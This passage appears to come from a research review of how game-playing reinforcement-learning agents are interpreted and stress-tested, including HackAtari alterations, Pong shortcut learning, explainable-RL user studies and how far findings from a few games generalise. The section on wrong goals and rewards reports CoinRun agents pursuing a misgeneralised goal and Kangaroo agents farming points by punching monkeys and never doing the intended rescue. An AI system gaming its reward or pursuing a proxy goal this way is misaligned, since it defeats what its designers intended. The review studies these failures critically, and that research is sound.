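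Some individual features are still suggestive. One was most active when the agent put a circle in bucket 1 at the start of an episode, a move that succeeded about half the time, as expected for a first guess. But Tan and colleagues didn't edit the features, so they can't tell whether the agent needs them to switch rules.

*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (Nagar and Tan, 2026) combined sparse autoencoders with interventions. It trained three small language models on tic-tac-toe using GRPO, a policy-gradient method. The trained models chose the best move in 27% to 76% of positions, depending on the setting, compared with at most 8% for untrained models answering in the same format.

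The autoencoder analysis suggested that training had reorganised the middle layers. In layer 12 of the largest model, positions separated more clearly by stage of the game after training and less clearly by whose turn it was. They hardly separated by strategic situation, such as having to block a win. This analysis relied on the main axis of a t-SNE plot, whose orientation is arbitrary. Probes on the original activations were more reliable. They identified the turn and the stage perfectly even before training. They became no better at identifying strategy or symmetry, so training had changed how prominent the information was without changing what was available.

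Patching then showed that the model did not choose its move where the most visible change occurred. Nagar and Tan took 100 pairs of similar boards with different best moves and copied activations from one board to the other. After this edit in layer 25 of 28, the model chose the other board's best move in 66 pairs, compared with 10 without patching and 12 when the activations came from an unrelated board. The same edit in layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect.

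### One agent in depth or many in outline

| Study | Game | Networks examined | Found again in a separately trained network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taufeeque and colleagues | Sokoban | One architecture, five runs | Yes for channels and weights; edits reported for one run |
| Bush and colleagues | Sokoban, briefly Mini PacMan | Four architectures in Sokoban, one agent each | Yes in Sokoban, including edits |
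| Jenner and colleagues | Chess | One | Not tested |
| Hilton and colleagues | CoinRun | One in depth, 14 for the diversity test | Readable features yes; edits on one agent |
| Tan and colleagues | Game of Hidden Rules | One | Not tested |
| Nagar and Tan | Tic-tac-toe | Three language models, training seed not varied | Probe results in all three |

The Atari Zoo compared filter weights across 55 games but couldn't show what any filter was for, whereas the Sokoban work can predict the effect of changing a particular activation, but only in one game. A broad comparison can show that two algorithms produce different networks, but explaining how the difference affects play requires identifying a circuit.

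The networks in the table are also unusually easy to interpret. The Sokoban channels match the layout of the board, and the chess network has a separate representation for each square. The standard Atari network loses this spatial correspondence in its fully connected layer. Success with circuits in Sokoban is therefore weak evidence that the same approach would work on a typical DQN agent.

Researchers also need to define what counts as finding the same circuit in another network. The definition should rest on function, because head numbers are as arbitrary as unit numbers. For example, the claim that some head in a chess network carries information from a future move's square to the current one can be tested in any network of that type. Taufeeque and colleagues took this approach when they turned their hand-made labels into an automatic rule. The rule was imperfect, with an F1 of 73.7%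 for box and agent channels, but it made four more networks easy to check.

Researchers could use the same approach to connect deep and broad studies by dissecting one agent, defining a measurable signature of the circuit, and searching for that signature across many runs and algorithms. But every agent in the table finished training with a policy-gradient method, except the chess network, which learned by imitation. These studies therefore can't show whether value-based or evolutionary agents develop similar circuits.

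## Altered games: finding out which cues an agent depends on

Researchers can test which cues an agent depends on by changing the game. Unlike circuit analysis, this doesn't require access to the network's weights or a detailed understanding of its layers. The researcher records the trained agent's score in the original game, changes one element, and has the same agent play again without further training. If removing an object doesn't lower the score, the agent didn't need that object. If the score falls, the agent may have depended on the object, though there are other explanations. The procedure is the same for every algorithm, so researchers can apply it to many agents.

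### Overwriting the console's memory

*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) alters Atari games by overwriting bytes of RAM during play. In Freeway, bytes 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars, and setting them all to 0 turns every car black. The right byte can be hard to find. Pong, for example, stores the height of the opponent's paddle in both byte 21 and byte 50. Changing byte 50 has no effect because the game replaces the value at the next step, so byte 21 is the one to change.

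One Pong variation, Lazy Enemy, makes the opponent stand still after it returns the ball, until the agent hits the ball back. At each step, the software checks whether the ball is travelling right, towards the agent. If it is, the software replaces the opponent's new height with the previous one:

if vₓ > 0, then yₜ ← yₜ₋₁,

where vₓ is the ball's horizontal speed and y is the height of the opponent's paddle. Everything else runs as usual.

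HackAtari began with 50 variations of 16 games and had more than 220 by 2025. It can change only what the RAM holds. For example, it can remove the monkeys from the game Kangaroo but can't move the ladders, because the RAM doesn't store their positions (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026, *JAXtari*). Reimplemented games such as those in Toybox avoid this limit.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

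Delfosse and colleagues discovered the Pong shortcut in Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents (SCoBots), whose policies are readable. A SCoBot starts with a list of the objects on the screen and their properties, such as position, and uses it to compute relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects. A small neural network learns with PPO to choose actions from these relations, and another algorithm then converts the network into a decision tree. Each stage is a "bottleneck" because later stages can use only the named quantities it passes on.

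In Pong, the tree relied mainly on the opponent's paddle rather than the ball. The ball flickers on the screen, so the paddle may be a more reliable guide to the ball's height.

Saliency maps did not reveal this in agents that learn from pixels. Maps of PPO and DQN agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, yet these agents could no longer return the ball when the opponent was invisible. Delfosse and colleagues see this as a reason to doubt that such maps are faithful. But the maps may have been accurate, because an agent can respond to all three objects and still need the opponent's paddle to position its own.

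Lazy Enemy is a fairer test than hiding the opponent because the ball and both paddles keep their normal appearance. The variation removes only the correlation between the opponent's height and the ball's. An agent that copies the opponent will stop moving and miss the ball, while one that follows the ball should do about as well as before.

Blüml and colleagues ran this test with agents from six algorithms. Five went from winning to losing heavily. PPO's score, for example, dropped from 18 to −15. IMPALA's only fell from 9 to 6, so learning from pixels doesn't always lead to the shortcut. Two other kinds of PPO agent received masks, which are simplified pictures marking where the objects are. These agents still won by about 12 points, even though the masks included the opponent.

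In *HackAtari*, Delfosse and colleagues had also trained new PPO agents on Lazy Enemy from the start. These agents scored 18, compared with −13 for PPO agents trained on ordinary Pong. The variation is therefore learnable, and the failure must come from what the agents learned in the ordinary game. This doesn't prove that they copied the opponent, because they had rarely if ever seen the ball approach while the opponent stood still. Tracking the agent's paddle would give more direct evidence than the score, because the paddle of an agent that copies the opponent should stop when the opponent's does.

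Delfosse and colleagues easily repaired the decision tree by removing the opponent from the list of objects and training again. The new agent scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 before. Agents rewarded for keeping their paddle close to the ball's height also didn't depend on the opponent.

### Six algorithms on 17 games

To find out how common such failures are, Blüml and colleagues tested DQN, its variants i-DQN and M-DQN, C51, PPO and IMPALA on 17 games, though C51 agents were available for only 12. Each game had one to four variations. The paper's text gives a total of 30, but its appendix lists 32. The agents played 30 episodes of each version, spread over three seeds, with no further training.

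Changing a game can also change how many points random play earns. The researchers therefore subtracted the score of random play before computing the performance change:

PC = [(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|,

where M is the agent's score and R the score of random play in the original game, and M′ and R′ are the same scores in the altered game. PPO scored 18 in Pong and random play about −21, a lead of 39 points. In Lazy Enemy, PPO's lead shrank to about 6 points, so the performance change was (6 − 39)/39, or −85%.

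To compare performance across games, the researchers also divided each agent's lead over random play by the lead expert human testers had. They then averaged only the middle half of the results so that a few extreme scores couldn't dominate the average.

All six algorithms did worse overall on the altered games. The researchers looked more closely at 15 games, with one variation each, that they also gave to human players. The table shows eight of these games, with the original score followed by the score in the altered version.

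| Game and change | People | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stops after its shot | −15 → −12 | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 8 → 10 | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Boxing: the player's character turns red | −3 → −1 | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Freeway: all cars stand still | 18 → 36 | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Space Invaders: shields move 3 pixels | 238 → 287 | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
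| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 997 → 674 | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Seaquest: no enemies | 2,626 → 12,192 | 5,916 → 268 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 |

IMPALA lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games. Based on the published scores, DQN, i-DQN, M-DQN and PPO each lost that much in 12 to 14 games, and C51 did in 8 of the 10 games for which it had agents. IMPALA was the most robust by this measure, but in Amidar it lost over 80% of its performance while i-DQN lost about 20%.

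Results on the 15 variations overstate how often agents fail, because the researchers picked variations on which most agents had done badly and they expected people to do well. In the full set of 32, some changes helped the agents. When the flying enemies in Star Gunner stood still, four of the six algorithms improved, and IMPALA's score rose from about 167,000 to 878,000.

A high average can also include complete failures. IMPALA stayed above the expert testers on average across the altered games, but it scored zero in the altered versions of Bank Heist, Frostbite, Kangaroo and Seaquest.

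### The comparison with people

Blüml and colleagues ran the human study to check whether the altered games were simply harder. They recruited 160 people online and analysed data from 128, after excluding those who didn't finish, stopped playing or had technical problems. One passage in the paper gives the number as 134. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and the altered version for 15 minutes each, in that order. Average scores rose from the original to the altered version in 13 of the 15 games, fell slightly in Bank Heist and fell clearly in Ms. Pac-Man.

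This is good evidence that most of the changes didn't make the games harder for people. It is weaker evidence that people adapt better than agents, because players always played the altered game last, when they had the most practice. Some players may also have known what to expect, since the sample instructions for Freeway say all the cars are stopped.

The human players also started from a low level. On average, they lost ordinary Pong by 15 points, as badly as DQN and PPO lost Lazy Enemy. In Space Invaders, DQN still outscored the average person after the alteration removed most of its score. So although the study shows whose scores fell, it doesn't show who played the altered games better.

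The Ms. Pac-Man result may not be reliable either. In *HackAtari*, where as few as three people played each game, the average score on a new maze rose from 4,592 to 6,149.

The paper's title describes deep reinforcement-learning agents as "not even close to human intelligence", but a footnote defines intelligence narrowly, as the ability to adapt to simplified versions of a task. Each agent had learned a single game from scratch, while the human players had years of experience with other games and with the world. The claim doesn't extend to general AI models, which the study didn't test.

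### Does a lower score reveal a shortcut?

Blüml and colleagues argue that when an agent fails at an easier version of its game, difficulty can't be the reason, so the agent must have relied on a shortcut. Their argument leaves out the possibility that the agent uses the right cue but no longer recognises it.

Turning the ball and paddle red in Breakout cut PPO's score from 391 to 4. The network probably identifies the ball or the paddle partly by its brightness. This is a weakness, but a different one from following the opponent in Pong. A good Breakout player should follow the ball, and the drop in score is no reason to think that the agent follows something else.

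Turning the bricks red had a much smaller effect. PPO scored 413 and DQN rose from 123 to 144, but i-DQN fell from 259 to 103. Beylier and colleagues had found that recolouring the bricks hurt DQN and QR-DQN but not A2C or PPO. The new scores match that finding for PPO but not for DQN, so the split between value-based and policy-gradient agents may depend on the colour chosen or on how the agents were trained. *Combining Pre-Trained Models for Enhanced Feature Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests agents on all 25 combinations of five player colours and five brick colours, which can show whether the player's colour and the bricks' colour have separate effects.

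Very small changes to a game can also cause large drops in score. In Space Invaders, DQN's score fell from 4,173 to 1,314 when the shields moved one pixel to the right and to 475 when they moved three. PPO's score hardly changed at one pixel and fell only slightly at three. DQN seems to have learned something tied to the exact position of the shields, but the scores don't show what.

Two versions of the same change can even reverse which agent scores higher. Freeway has two variations in which all the cars stand still, and in one of them the cars are at the edge of the screen. PPO scored 39 and IMPALA 11 in that version, but in the other PPO scored about 8 and IMPALA 35. PPO may have learned to wait for a car to pass, which never happens if the car is parked. In that case, it was responding to the right objects but had learned a rule that works only when they move.

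Delfosse and colleagues note that minor differences in implementation are enough to prevent policies from transferring directly between two independently written simulators of the same game. An agent's failure in an altered game is therefore weak evidence that it relies on any particular shortcut.

A better test would pair each change with a control that looks equally unfamiliar but leaves the suspected cue intact. In Pong, a researcher could recolour the opponent's paddle but still have it follow the ball. An agent that fails in Lazy Enemy but plays well with the new colour probably depends on the paddle's movement. If it fails both tests, the cause is harder to identify.

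Another control is to train new agents on the altered game, as Delfosse and colleagues did for nine variations in *HackAtari*. In seven of them, the new PPO agents did better on the altered game than agents trained on the original. When the player could punch with only one arm in Boxing, for example, the new agents scored 82 instead of 2. The exceptions were Kangaroo without monkeys and coconuts and Donkey Kong without barrels, where even the new agents scored zero. People did much better in both than in the original games, so removing the hazards had made the games easier to play. But it hadn't made them easier to learn by trial and error, because the agents rarely or never reached a reward.

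### Wrong cues, wrong goals and wrong rewards

Agents can also fail because they pursue a different goal from the one the researcher intended. The usual example is CoinRun, a game in which the agent has to reach a coin. Delfosse and colleagues describe an experiment in which di Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents ran to the end of the level instead of to the coin.

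This is known as goal misgeneralisation. The agent can still play competently, but it pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only during training. CoinRun's varied levels don't prevent the problem if the coin is always in the same place.

In Kangaroo, the problem is the reward. According to the game's documentation, the player is a mother kangaroo who has to climb to the top floor to rescue her joey. But agents learned to stay on the ground floor and punch monkeys, because this earned them about 4.5 times as many points as the rescue. When Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for moving towards the joey, their SCoBots completed the level every time.

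Kangaroo agents that punch monkeys have learned that doing so earns points. Removing the monkeys removes those points, so the agents' near-zero scores don't show that they misread the screen. The same may be true in Seaquest, where shooting enemies is a major source of points. People still scored over 12,000 without enemies, so other points were available, but an agent that had learned only to shoot enemies would not have known how to earn them.

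### Agents that work from objects

If agents fail because they depend on particular pixels, giving them a description of the objects instead might help. Blüml and colleagues tested several such PPO agents, some of which received masks, while others, including SCoBots, received lists of objects and their properties.

The agents that used masks coped well with most colour changes. In a recoloured version of River Raid, ordinary PPO's score fell from 16,186 to 368, well below the 1,476 that random play earned, while two mask agents stayed close to their original scores of about 8,000. This robustness is largely built in, since these agents don't have to recognise objects by their colour, so it doesn't show that they learned a better strategy.

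Changes to the gameplay were a better test of strategy, and most of them still caused large drops in performance. SCoBots did best, losing less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games. However, all the object-based agents scored zero when the monkeys and coconuts were removed from Kangaroo, as ordinary PPO did. Giving an agent a list of objects doesn't change which behaviour earns the most reward.

Some of the most stable agents were weak even before the games were altered. In Breakout, two kinds of agent kept exactly the same score when the ball and paddle changed colour, but those scores were only 38 and 21, compared with 391 for ordinary PPO in the original game.

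### Network or algorithm?

Blüml and colleagues conclude that an agent's architecture affects its ability to adapt more than its learning algorithm does. For agents that learn from pixels, their main evidence is IMPALA, which had a more complex network than the value-based agents. But IMPALA also uses a different learning algorithm, so the comparison can't separate the effect of architecture from that of the algorithm. They suggest elsewhere in the paper that IMPALA's advantage may come from its algorithm, including the way it corrects for experience collected with older versions of the policy.

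It is also unclear which network PPO used. According to the main text, it used the standard network from the *Nature* paper, but the appendix describes one in the style of IMPALA's. If the appendix is right, PPO lost more than half its performance in 13 of the 15 games despite having a network similar to IMPALA's, which would count against the architectural explanation. Training both algorithms with both networks would show whether that explanation is correct.

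### Faster tests on rebuilt games

Controls like these require training many more agents, which is slow on an emulator. Delfosse and colleagues have rebuilt more than 45 Atari games to run directly on graphics processors. In their JAXtari software, a PPO agent that learns from pixels can complete 100 million steps in under an hour. Researchers can also edit the rules, for example to move the ladders in Kangaroo or penalise punching.

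The first tests covered PPO agents on 15 games, with three runs each. Scores fell in most combinations of game and variation, including variations that simplified the game or changed only the objects' appearance. These results extend the earlier finding to a wider range of changes, but because the tests used only PPO, they can't show whether IMPALA's advantage would persist. The rebuilt games may also differ from the originals in details such as timing and collisions.

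Delfosse and colleagues caution that some variations aren't meaningful tests because they change the objective or the best strategy. They recommend reporting changes to appearance, game dynamics and rewards separately. Faster training makes it practical to vary these features while an agent learns. For example, researchers could train Pong agents against opponents that don't always follow the ball, then check whether the agents still depend on the opponent's paddle.

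## Whether explanations help people or programs find faults in agents

Altering a game can reveal that an agent has a fault, but someone still has to find the cause and fix it. Researchers often present saliency maps and similar tools as aids for this work, but few have tested whether they help. A survey of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) found user studies in only 16, as Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. Existing studies use different criteria for a good explanation.

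### Four ways to judge an explanation

In *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) treat each kind of evaluation as an answer to what it means to understand something. They describe three existing kinds and propose another, based on how much explanations help fix bugs.

| What researchers measure | What it can show | What it can miss |
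|---|---|---|
| Ratings of satisfaction, trust or understanding | Whether people like the explanation | Whether they learned anything true about the agent |
| Faithfulness to the network | Whether the explanation matches what drives the output | Whether anyone can use it |
| Predictions of the agent's actions or goal | Whether people have a correct picture of the agent | Whether they could trace and fix a fault |
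| Repair of a broken agent | Whether the explanation leads to a better agent | Whether the repairer understood the agent |

Ratings are the easiest measure to collect, but also the most easily skewed. A map that highlights the ball in Pong looks sensible, so people may rate it highly even if the agent follows the opponent's paddle. *XRL-Bench* avoids ratings partly because people tend to favour simple explanations and may reward persuasive ones. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, still want to test explanations on people, but by measuring what people can do with them, with ratings as a complement.

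### Picking out the flawed agent

*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus and colleagues) included an early test of this kind. Thirty-one students watched videos of two of the paper's Breakout agents, the overfitted one, which copied an expert's moves from extra pixels, and its control. They watched first without saliency maps and then with them. Without the maps, 11 students (35.5%) judged the control agent's strategy more robust and 15 chose the overfitted agent. With the maps, 18 (58.1%) chose the control agent and 8 the overfitted one. Both times, five couldn't tell.

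The maps also changed what students thought the overfitted agent was looking at. Without the maps, 21 of the 31 named the ball, but with them, 21 named the extra pixels.

No comparison group watched the plain videos twice, so seeing the videos again could explain part of the change. The students' comments suggest that the maps mattered, because those who switched generally mentioned the green dots that the overfitted agent responded to. But this shortcut was easy to spot, and a map that highlights the opponent's paddle in Pong would look much less suspicious.

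*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson and colleagues, 2021) used a different kind of explanation, called a counterfactual state. This is a screen changed as little as possible so that the agent would choose another action. For example, if an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man takes a long route to a pill but would take the short one with a ghost removed from the screen, the ghost was probably the reason for the detour.

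To make such screens, one network compresses the original screen into a description from which the agent's action is hard to guess. A generator learns to rebuild the screen from this description and the agent's action probabilities. When researchers give the generator different probabilities, it produces an altered screen.

The user study covered one game, Space Invaders, and used a normal agent and one that couldn't see its own ship. Before seeing counterfactual states, 57% of participants identified the flawed agent, and 90% did afterwards. Counterfactual states also worked better than a simpler alternative, similar screens taken from the actual game. This comparison makes the result stronger than the one in Breakout, because seeing the agents a second time can't explain why one kind of screen helped more than the other.

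### A useful explanation can be wrong

In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) later tested the counterfactual states from Olson's method by feeding the altered screens back into the two Space Invaders agents. The normal agent chose the action the screen was meant to produce only 18% of the time, and the flawed agent did so 17% of the time.

The method therefore helped people find the flaw even though most of its counterfactuals were false. Huber and colleagues think it worked because the generator tends to leave irrelevant objects unchanged. Participants only had to notice that the flawed agent's ship stayed the same while other objects changed. How those objects changed didn't matter for this task, but it would matter to someone trying to learn the agent's strategy.

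Their own method treats the problem as image translation, like turning a photo of a horse into one of a zebra. It sorts recorded screens by the action the agent chose, then trains a network to turn a screen from one group into a screen that could belong to another. The network learns to produce screens that look real, that a classifier assigns to the intended action, and that it can translate back into the original. The agents chose the intended action on 53% to 70% of the generated screens in Space Invaders and on 46% to 59% in Ms. Pac-Man.

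For a user study, Huber and colleagues trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One had the game's normal rewards, where eating blue ghosts earns the most points. Another earned points only for eating power pills, and the third earned a point for every step it survived. Participants saw five screens from each agent's play and picked the objects that mattered most to that agent, scoring up to three points in total. The 23 people who saw the new counterfactuals averaged 1.65 points, compared with 1.18 for the 28 who saw counterfactuals from Olson's method and 0.80 for the 30 who saw none.

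The advantage over no explanation is statistically clear (p = 0.001), but the groups may not have been equally attentive. Each group started with 30 people. The researchers excluded anyone who never looked at a counterfactual, a rule that couldn't apply to the group that wasn't shown any. They removed seven people from the group with the new method and none from the group without explanations.

Participants then chose an agent to play for them, either to score more or to survive longer. Neither kind of counterfactual helped them choose. Huber and colleagues suggest that people expected an agent that survived longer to score more, whereas an aggressive agent can score many points by eating blue ghosts. Knowing an agent's goals is of limited use to someone who doesn't know the game well enough to judge the agent's strategy.

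People who saw counterfactuals from the new method understood the agents best, but they were apparently less satisfied than people who saw no counterfactuals, who understood the agents least. A one-sided test of whether the new method's users were more satisfied gave p = 0.996, so the difference ran strongly in the opposite direction. After the first task, people who saw no counterfactuals gave an average satisfaction rating of 3.77 out of 5, and those who saw counterfactuals from Olson's method gave 3.20. Some participants complained about visual flaws in the generated screens.

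### Guessing an agent's goal in Ms. Pac-Man

Towers and colleagues compared four kinds of explanation on the same 100 people, recruited online. They trained four DQN agents on Ms. Pac-Man, each rewarded for a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. For each question, participants saw a screen with an explanation, said which goal the agent was pursuing, and stated their confidence. Each person answered four questions per kind of explanation, for 1,600 answers in all. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

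In the table, confident answers are those that participants marked "confident" or "very confident".

| Explanation | Correct | Confident answers | Correct when confident | Rated understanding (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent's play from a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of the rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
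| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

People were confident in over half of their answers, but only about 38% of those were correct. Accuracy mostly rose with confidence for the video but not for the action description, where "very confident" answers were right 21% of the time. People felt they understood the action description almost as well as the video, although it barely helped them. They rated the reward forecast lowest, yet their answers with it were the second most accurate.

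The forecast ranked second because of its results on a single goal. Participants recognised the agent that was trying to lose a life about half the time, because it was the only one whose forecast included negative rewards. On the other three goals, their accuracy was close to chance. With saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that the parts of the screen people consider important for a given goal differ from those that influence the network.

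Saliency maps may still help people find faults. SARFA explains a single action, but the test was about a goal that takes many actions to reach. In the Breakout study, participants only had to notice that the agent was responding to something odd, which a map can show directly. The video's success is also hard to interpret because the video shows the agent playing. A plain recording might have worked as well, but the study didn't test one and had no group without explanations. Three of the four explanations, including the two most accurate, came from earlier work by Towers, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

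Each of these user studies tested people on only one game. Greydanus and colleagues had built overfitted agents for three games but showed participants only Breakout. Both larger comparisons of strategies and goals used Ms. Pac-Man. Most participants were students or online workers, but an agent's developers are the people most likely to debug it.

### Letting a coding agent attempt the repair

Rachum and colleagues propose a cheaper test called EvalXRL, in which a language model takes the developer's place. The researchers break a reinforcement-learning agent on purpose and give the model its source code, its weights and one explanation method. The model can run experiments, apply the method repeatedly to test its ideas, retrain the agent and submit a repair. A separate program that the model can't alter then measures how well the repaired agent performs:

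score = (P_repaired − P_broken) / (P_clean − P_broken),

where P is performance and "clean" refers to an agent trained without the fault. The main score cannot go below 0 or above 1. If the clean agent earns 100 points, the broken one 40 and the repaired one 85, the score is 45/60 = 0.75.

A skilled programmer might fix the agent without an explanation, so the model also attempts every repair without one. If it reaches 70 points that way, it scores 0.5, and the explanation method gets credit only for the remaining 0.25. In another control, the model receives a description of the fault. This shows how much of the difficulty lies in the repair itself.

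In one planned fault, an agent that collects treasure on a six-by-six grid has a discount factor γ of 0.3 instead of 0.99. A 10-point treasure five steps away then counts for only 10 × 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.02, while a 1-point treasure one step away counts for 0.3, so the agent chooses small treasures nearby. Other faults include a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high and a traffic-light controller trained on quiet roads but used at rush hour.

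Rachum and colleagues expect that at least one explanation method will make some repairs worse by pointing to a real symptom that isn't the cause. They cite a 2020 study in which Lakkaraju and Bastani used misleading explanations to manipulate users' trust in a classifier. They also cite earlier tests on language models in which explanations often failed to help. In one test, a model predicted another model's behaviour no better with any of the explanation methods than with no explanation.

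EvalXRL is still a design. Rachum and colleagues leave the pilot to a follow-up paper, and no results appear to have come out by early December 2026. The coding model's access to the source code will probably be a problem. It might notice a discount factor of 0.3 just by reading the settings, and then an explanation would add little. Faults such as the traffic example are better tests because the code contains no error. Results may also depend on how well the researchers package each method's instructions, and a format that suits a language model may not suit a person. The researchers plan to compare the model's verdicts with those of about 12 people.

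The planned environments are the treasure grid, data-centre cooling and traffic lights, with no Atari games. A related benchmark by Natan, Stern and Kalech uses environments from the Gym software library to test algorithms that diagnose faults in agents. *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, by Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues, evaluates language models' explanations of agents' failures for qualities such as coherence and helpfulness, which is a less direct test than repair.

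### Expressing a behaviour as a number

To compare explanations of the same fault, researchers first have to agree on what the fault is. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, define a behaviour measure as any function that assigns a number to a policy:

m: Π → ℝ,

where Π is the set of possible policies. A higher number means that the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. The idea comes from evolutionary computation, where researchers use such measures to search for agents that behave differently from one another.

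In a driving simulator, for example, tailgating could be measured as the average of 1 − π(slow down | o) over a fixed set of observations o with another car close ahead. If an agent slows down with probability 0.9 in half of these observations and 0.3 in the rest, its tailgating score is 0.4. The measure uses only the agent's action probabilities, so the agent doesn't have to drive. Rachum and colleagues defined a similar measure for moves that lead to a crash, using six hand-picked observations, and tracked it while a PPO agent trained. They also describe how three existing explanation methods could use such a measure, for instance to find the training experiences that strengthened a behaviour, but haven't implemented any of them.

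The definition doesn't depend on how the agent was trained, so it could support comparisons between algorithms. In Pong, a researcher could collect screens on which the ball is above the agent's paddle and the opponent's paddle is below it, or the reverse, and compute

m(π) = average of [π(towards the ball | o) − π(towards the opponent's height | o)].

An agent that follows the ball would score close to 1, and one that copies the opponent close to −1. The same screens would work for PPO, DQN and ES agents. DQN has no action probabilities, but the researcher can give its chosen action a probability of 1 and the others 0. The measure then doesn't change smoothly with the weights, so explanation methods that need the measure's gradient can't be used.

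Choosing the screens is harder than writing the formula. Rachum and colleagues warn that a policy may act arbitrarily in situations it never visits, and in ordinary Pong the ball and the opponent are almost never far apart in height. Two agents can also show the same behaviour at different moments. If one driver starts to overtake 20 metres behind a car and another starts at 10 metres, a measure based on the 20-metre position would miss the second. Likewise, a Pong agent that waits until the ball is near before moving would score about 0 on screens where the ball is far away, even if it follows the ball well.

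## How far findings from a few games can be generalised

A behaviour measure such as the one for Pong describes only the agents researchers apply it to. Whether the result holds more widely depends on how many games, algorithms and runs researchers tested and how they chose them.

### How many games, algorithms and runs

| Study | Games | Algorithms | Runs per algorithm and game |
|---|---|---|---|
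| Zahavy and colleagues | 3 | DQN | Apparently one |
| Dann and colleagues | 49 | DQN | Apparently one |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 6 | A3C | Apparently one |
| Such and colleagues | 55 for one measure, 13 for most other numerical tests, 1 to 3 for pictures | Up to 7 | At least three in the collection, often one in the pictures |
| Atrey and colleagues | 2 | A2C | Apparently one |
| Anand and colleagues, trained agents | 22 | PPO | Not stated |
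| Guo and colleagues, main experiment | 6 | PPO | Five |
| Huber and colleagues, saliency tests | 4 | DQN | One |
| Beylier and colleagues | 4 | A2C, PPO, DQN, QR-DQN | Ten |
| Blüml and colleagues | 17 | Six, one of them on only 12 games | Three seeds |
| Halvagal and colleagues | 1 for similarity, 3 for transfer | DQN and PPO, plus QR-DQN for transfer | One for similarity, three for transfer |

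The study by Blüml and colleagues is unclear about what its three seeds are. The main text describes at least three evaluation seeds per agent, which change the course of play but leave the network the same. A figure caption describes three separately trained agents, which would be much better evidence that a failure recurs across training runs.

None of these papers describes choosing its games at random. Anand and colleagues included the 22 games for which they could find and verify the important variables in annotated code. Blüml and colleagues used games with publicly available agents, and Huber and colleagues picked two games that DQN plays well and two that it plays badly. These choices are sensible, but any of them could favour games in which a particular result is more likely.

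### Why the same games recur

Breakout appears in all seven of the studies above that cover six games or fewer. Pong appears in three of them and Seaquest in two. Seaquest is also in every picture-based analysis of the Atari Zoo.

Researchers reuse the same few games partly out of habit. *Atari-5* (Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter, 2022) lists the games used in influential papers. An early version of DQN, from 2013, was tested on seven games, including Pong, Breakout and Seaquest, and the A3C paper reused five of them. Using the same games was the easiest way for later researchers to compare their agents with published ones.

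Pong and Breakout are also convenient because agents learn them easily and there is little on the screen to interpret. Anand and colleagues labelled only six variables for Pong. They labelled 35 for Breakout, but 31 of these are miscellaneous, mostly recording which bricks remain, and the other four are the paddle's position, the ball's two coordinates, and the score. On such a screen, it is usually easy to tell what a bright spot on a saliency map represents. Seaquest is busier, with 18 variables compared with a median of 10 across the 22 games, but its objects are distinct and its oxygen rule makes differences in strategy easy to see.

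The features that make Pong and Breakout convenient to study also make them unusual. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) points out that people originally played both games with a rotating paddle controller, while most Atari games used a joystick. The Arcade Learning Environment reduces the paddle's continuous movement to a few discrete actions. An agent can play either game well by tracking a few positions, so if an agent trained on Pong has a simple representation, the reason may be that Pong is simple.

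### What three games out of three can show

Suppose a researcher draws three of 55 games at random, trains an agent on each, and finds the same trait in all three agents, such as a filter that follows the player's character. If K of the 55 games produce this trait, the chance that all three games in the draw do so is

P = K(K − 1)(K − 2) / (55 × 54 × 53).

If K = 21 of the 55 games have the trait, the chance that three games picked at random all have it is 7,980/157,410, or 5.07%. If K = 20, the chance is 4.35%. Researchers usually rule out a value of K if it would produce such a strong result less than 5% of the time, which rules out 20 but not 21. Finding the trait in all three games tested is therefore compatible with its being absent from 34 of the 55.

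If K of the 55 games have the trait, the chance that all n games in a random draw have it is C(K, n)/C(55, n), where C(K, n) is the number of ways to choose n games from K. The table shows the smallest K that the 5% test does not reject when every game in the draw has the trait.

| Games drawn at random, all with the trait | Fewest of the 55 games that could have it | Chance of the result in that case |
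|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5.5% |
| 3 | 21 | 5.1% |
| 5 | 32 | 5.8% |
| 13 | 45 | 5.0% |
| 22 | 50 | 6.8% |

These are lower limits, not best guesses. Five games are enough to show that a trait occurs in more than half of the 55, but showing that it occurs in nearly all of them takes about 20. One exception among 13 games lowers the limit from 45 to 40.

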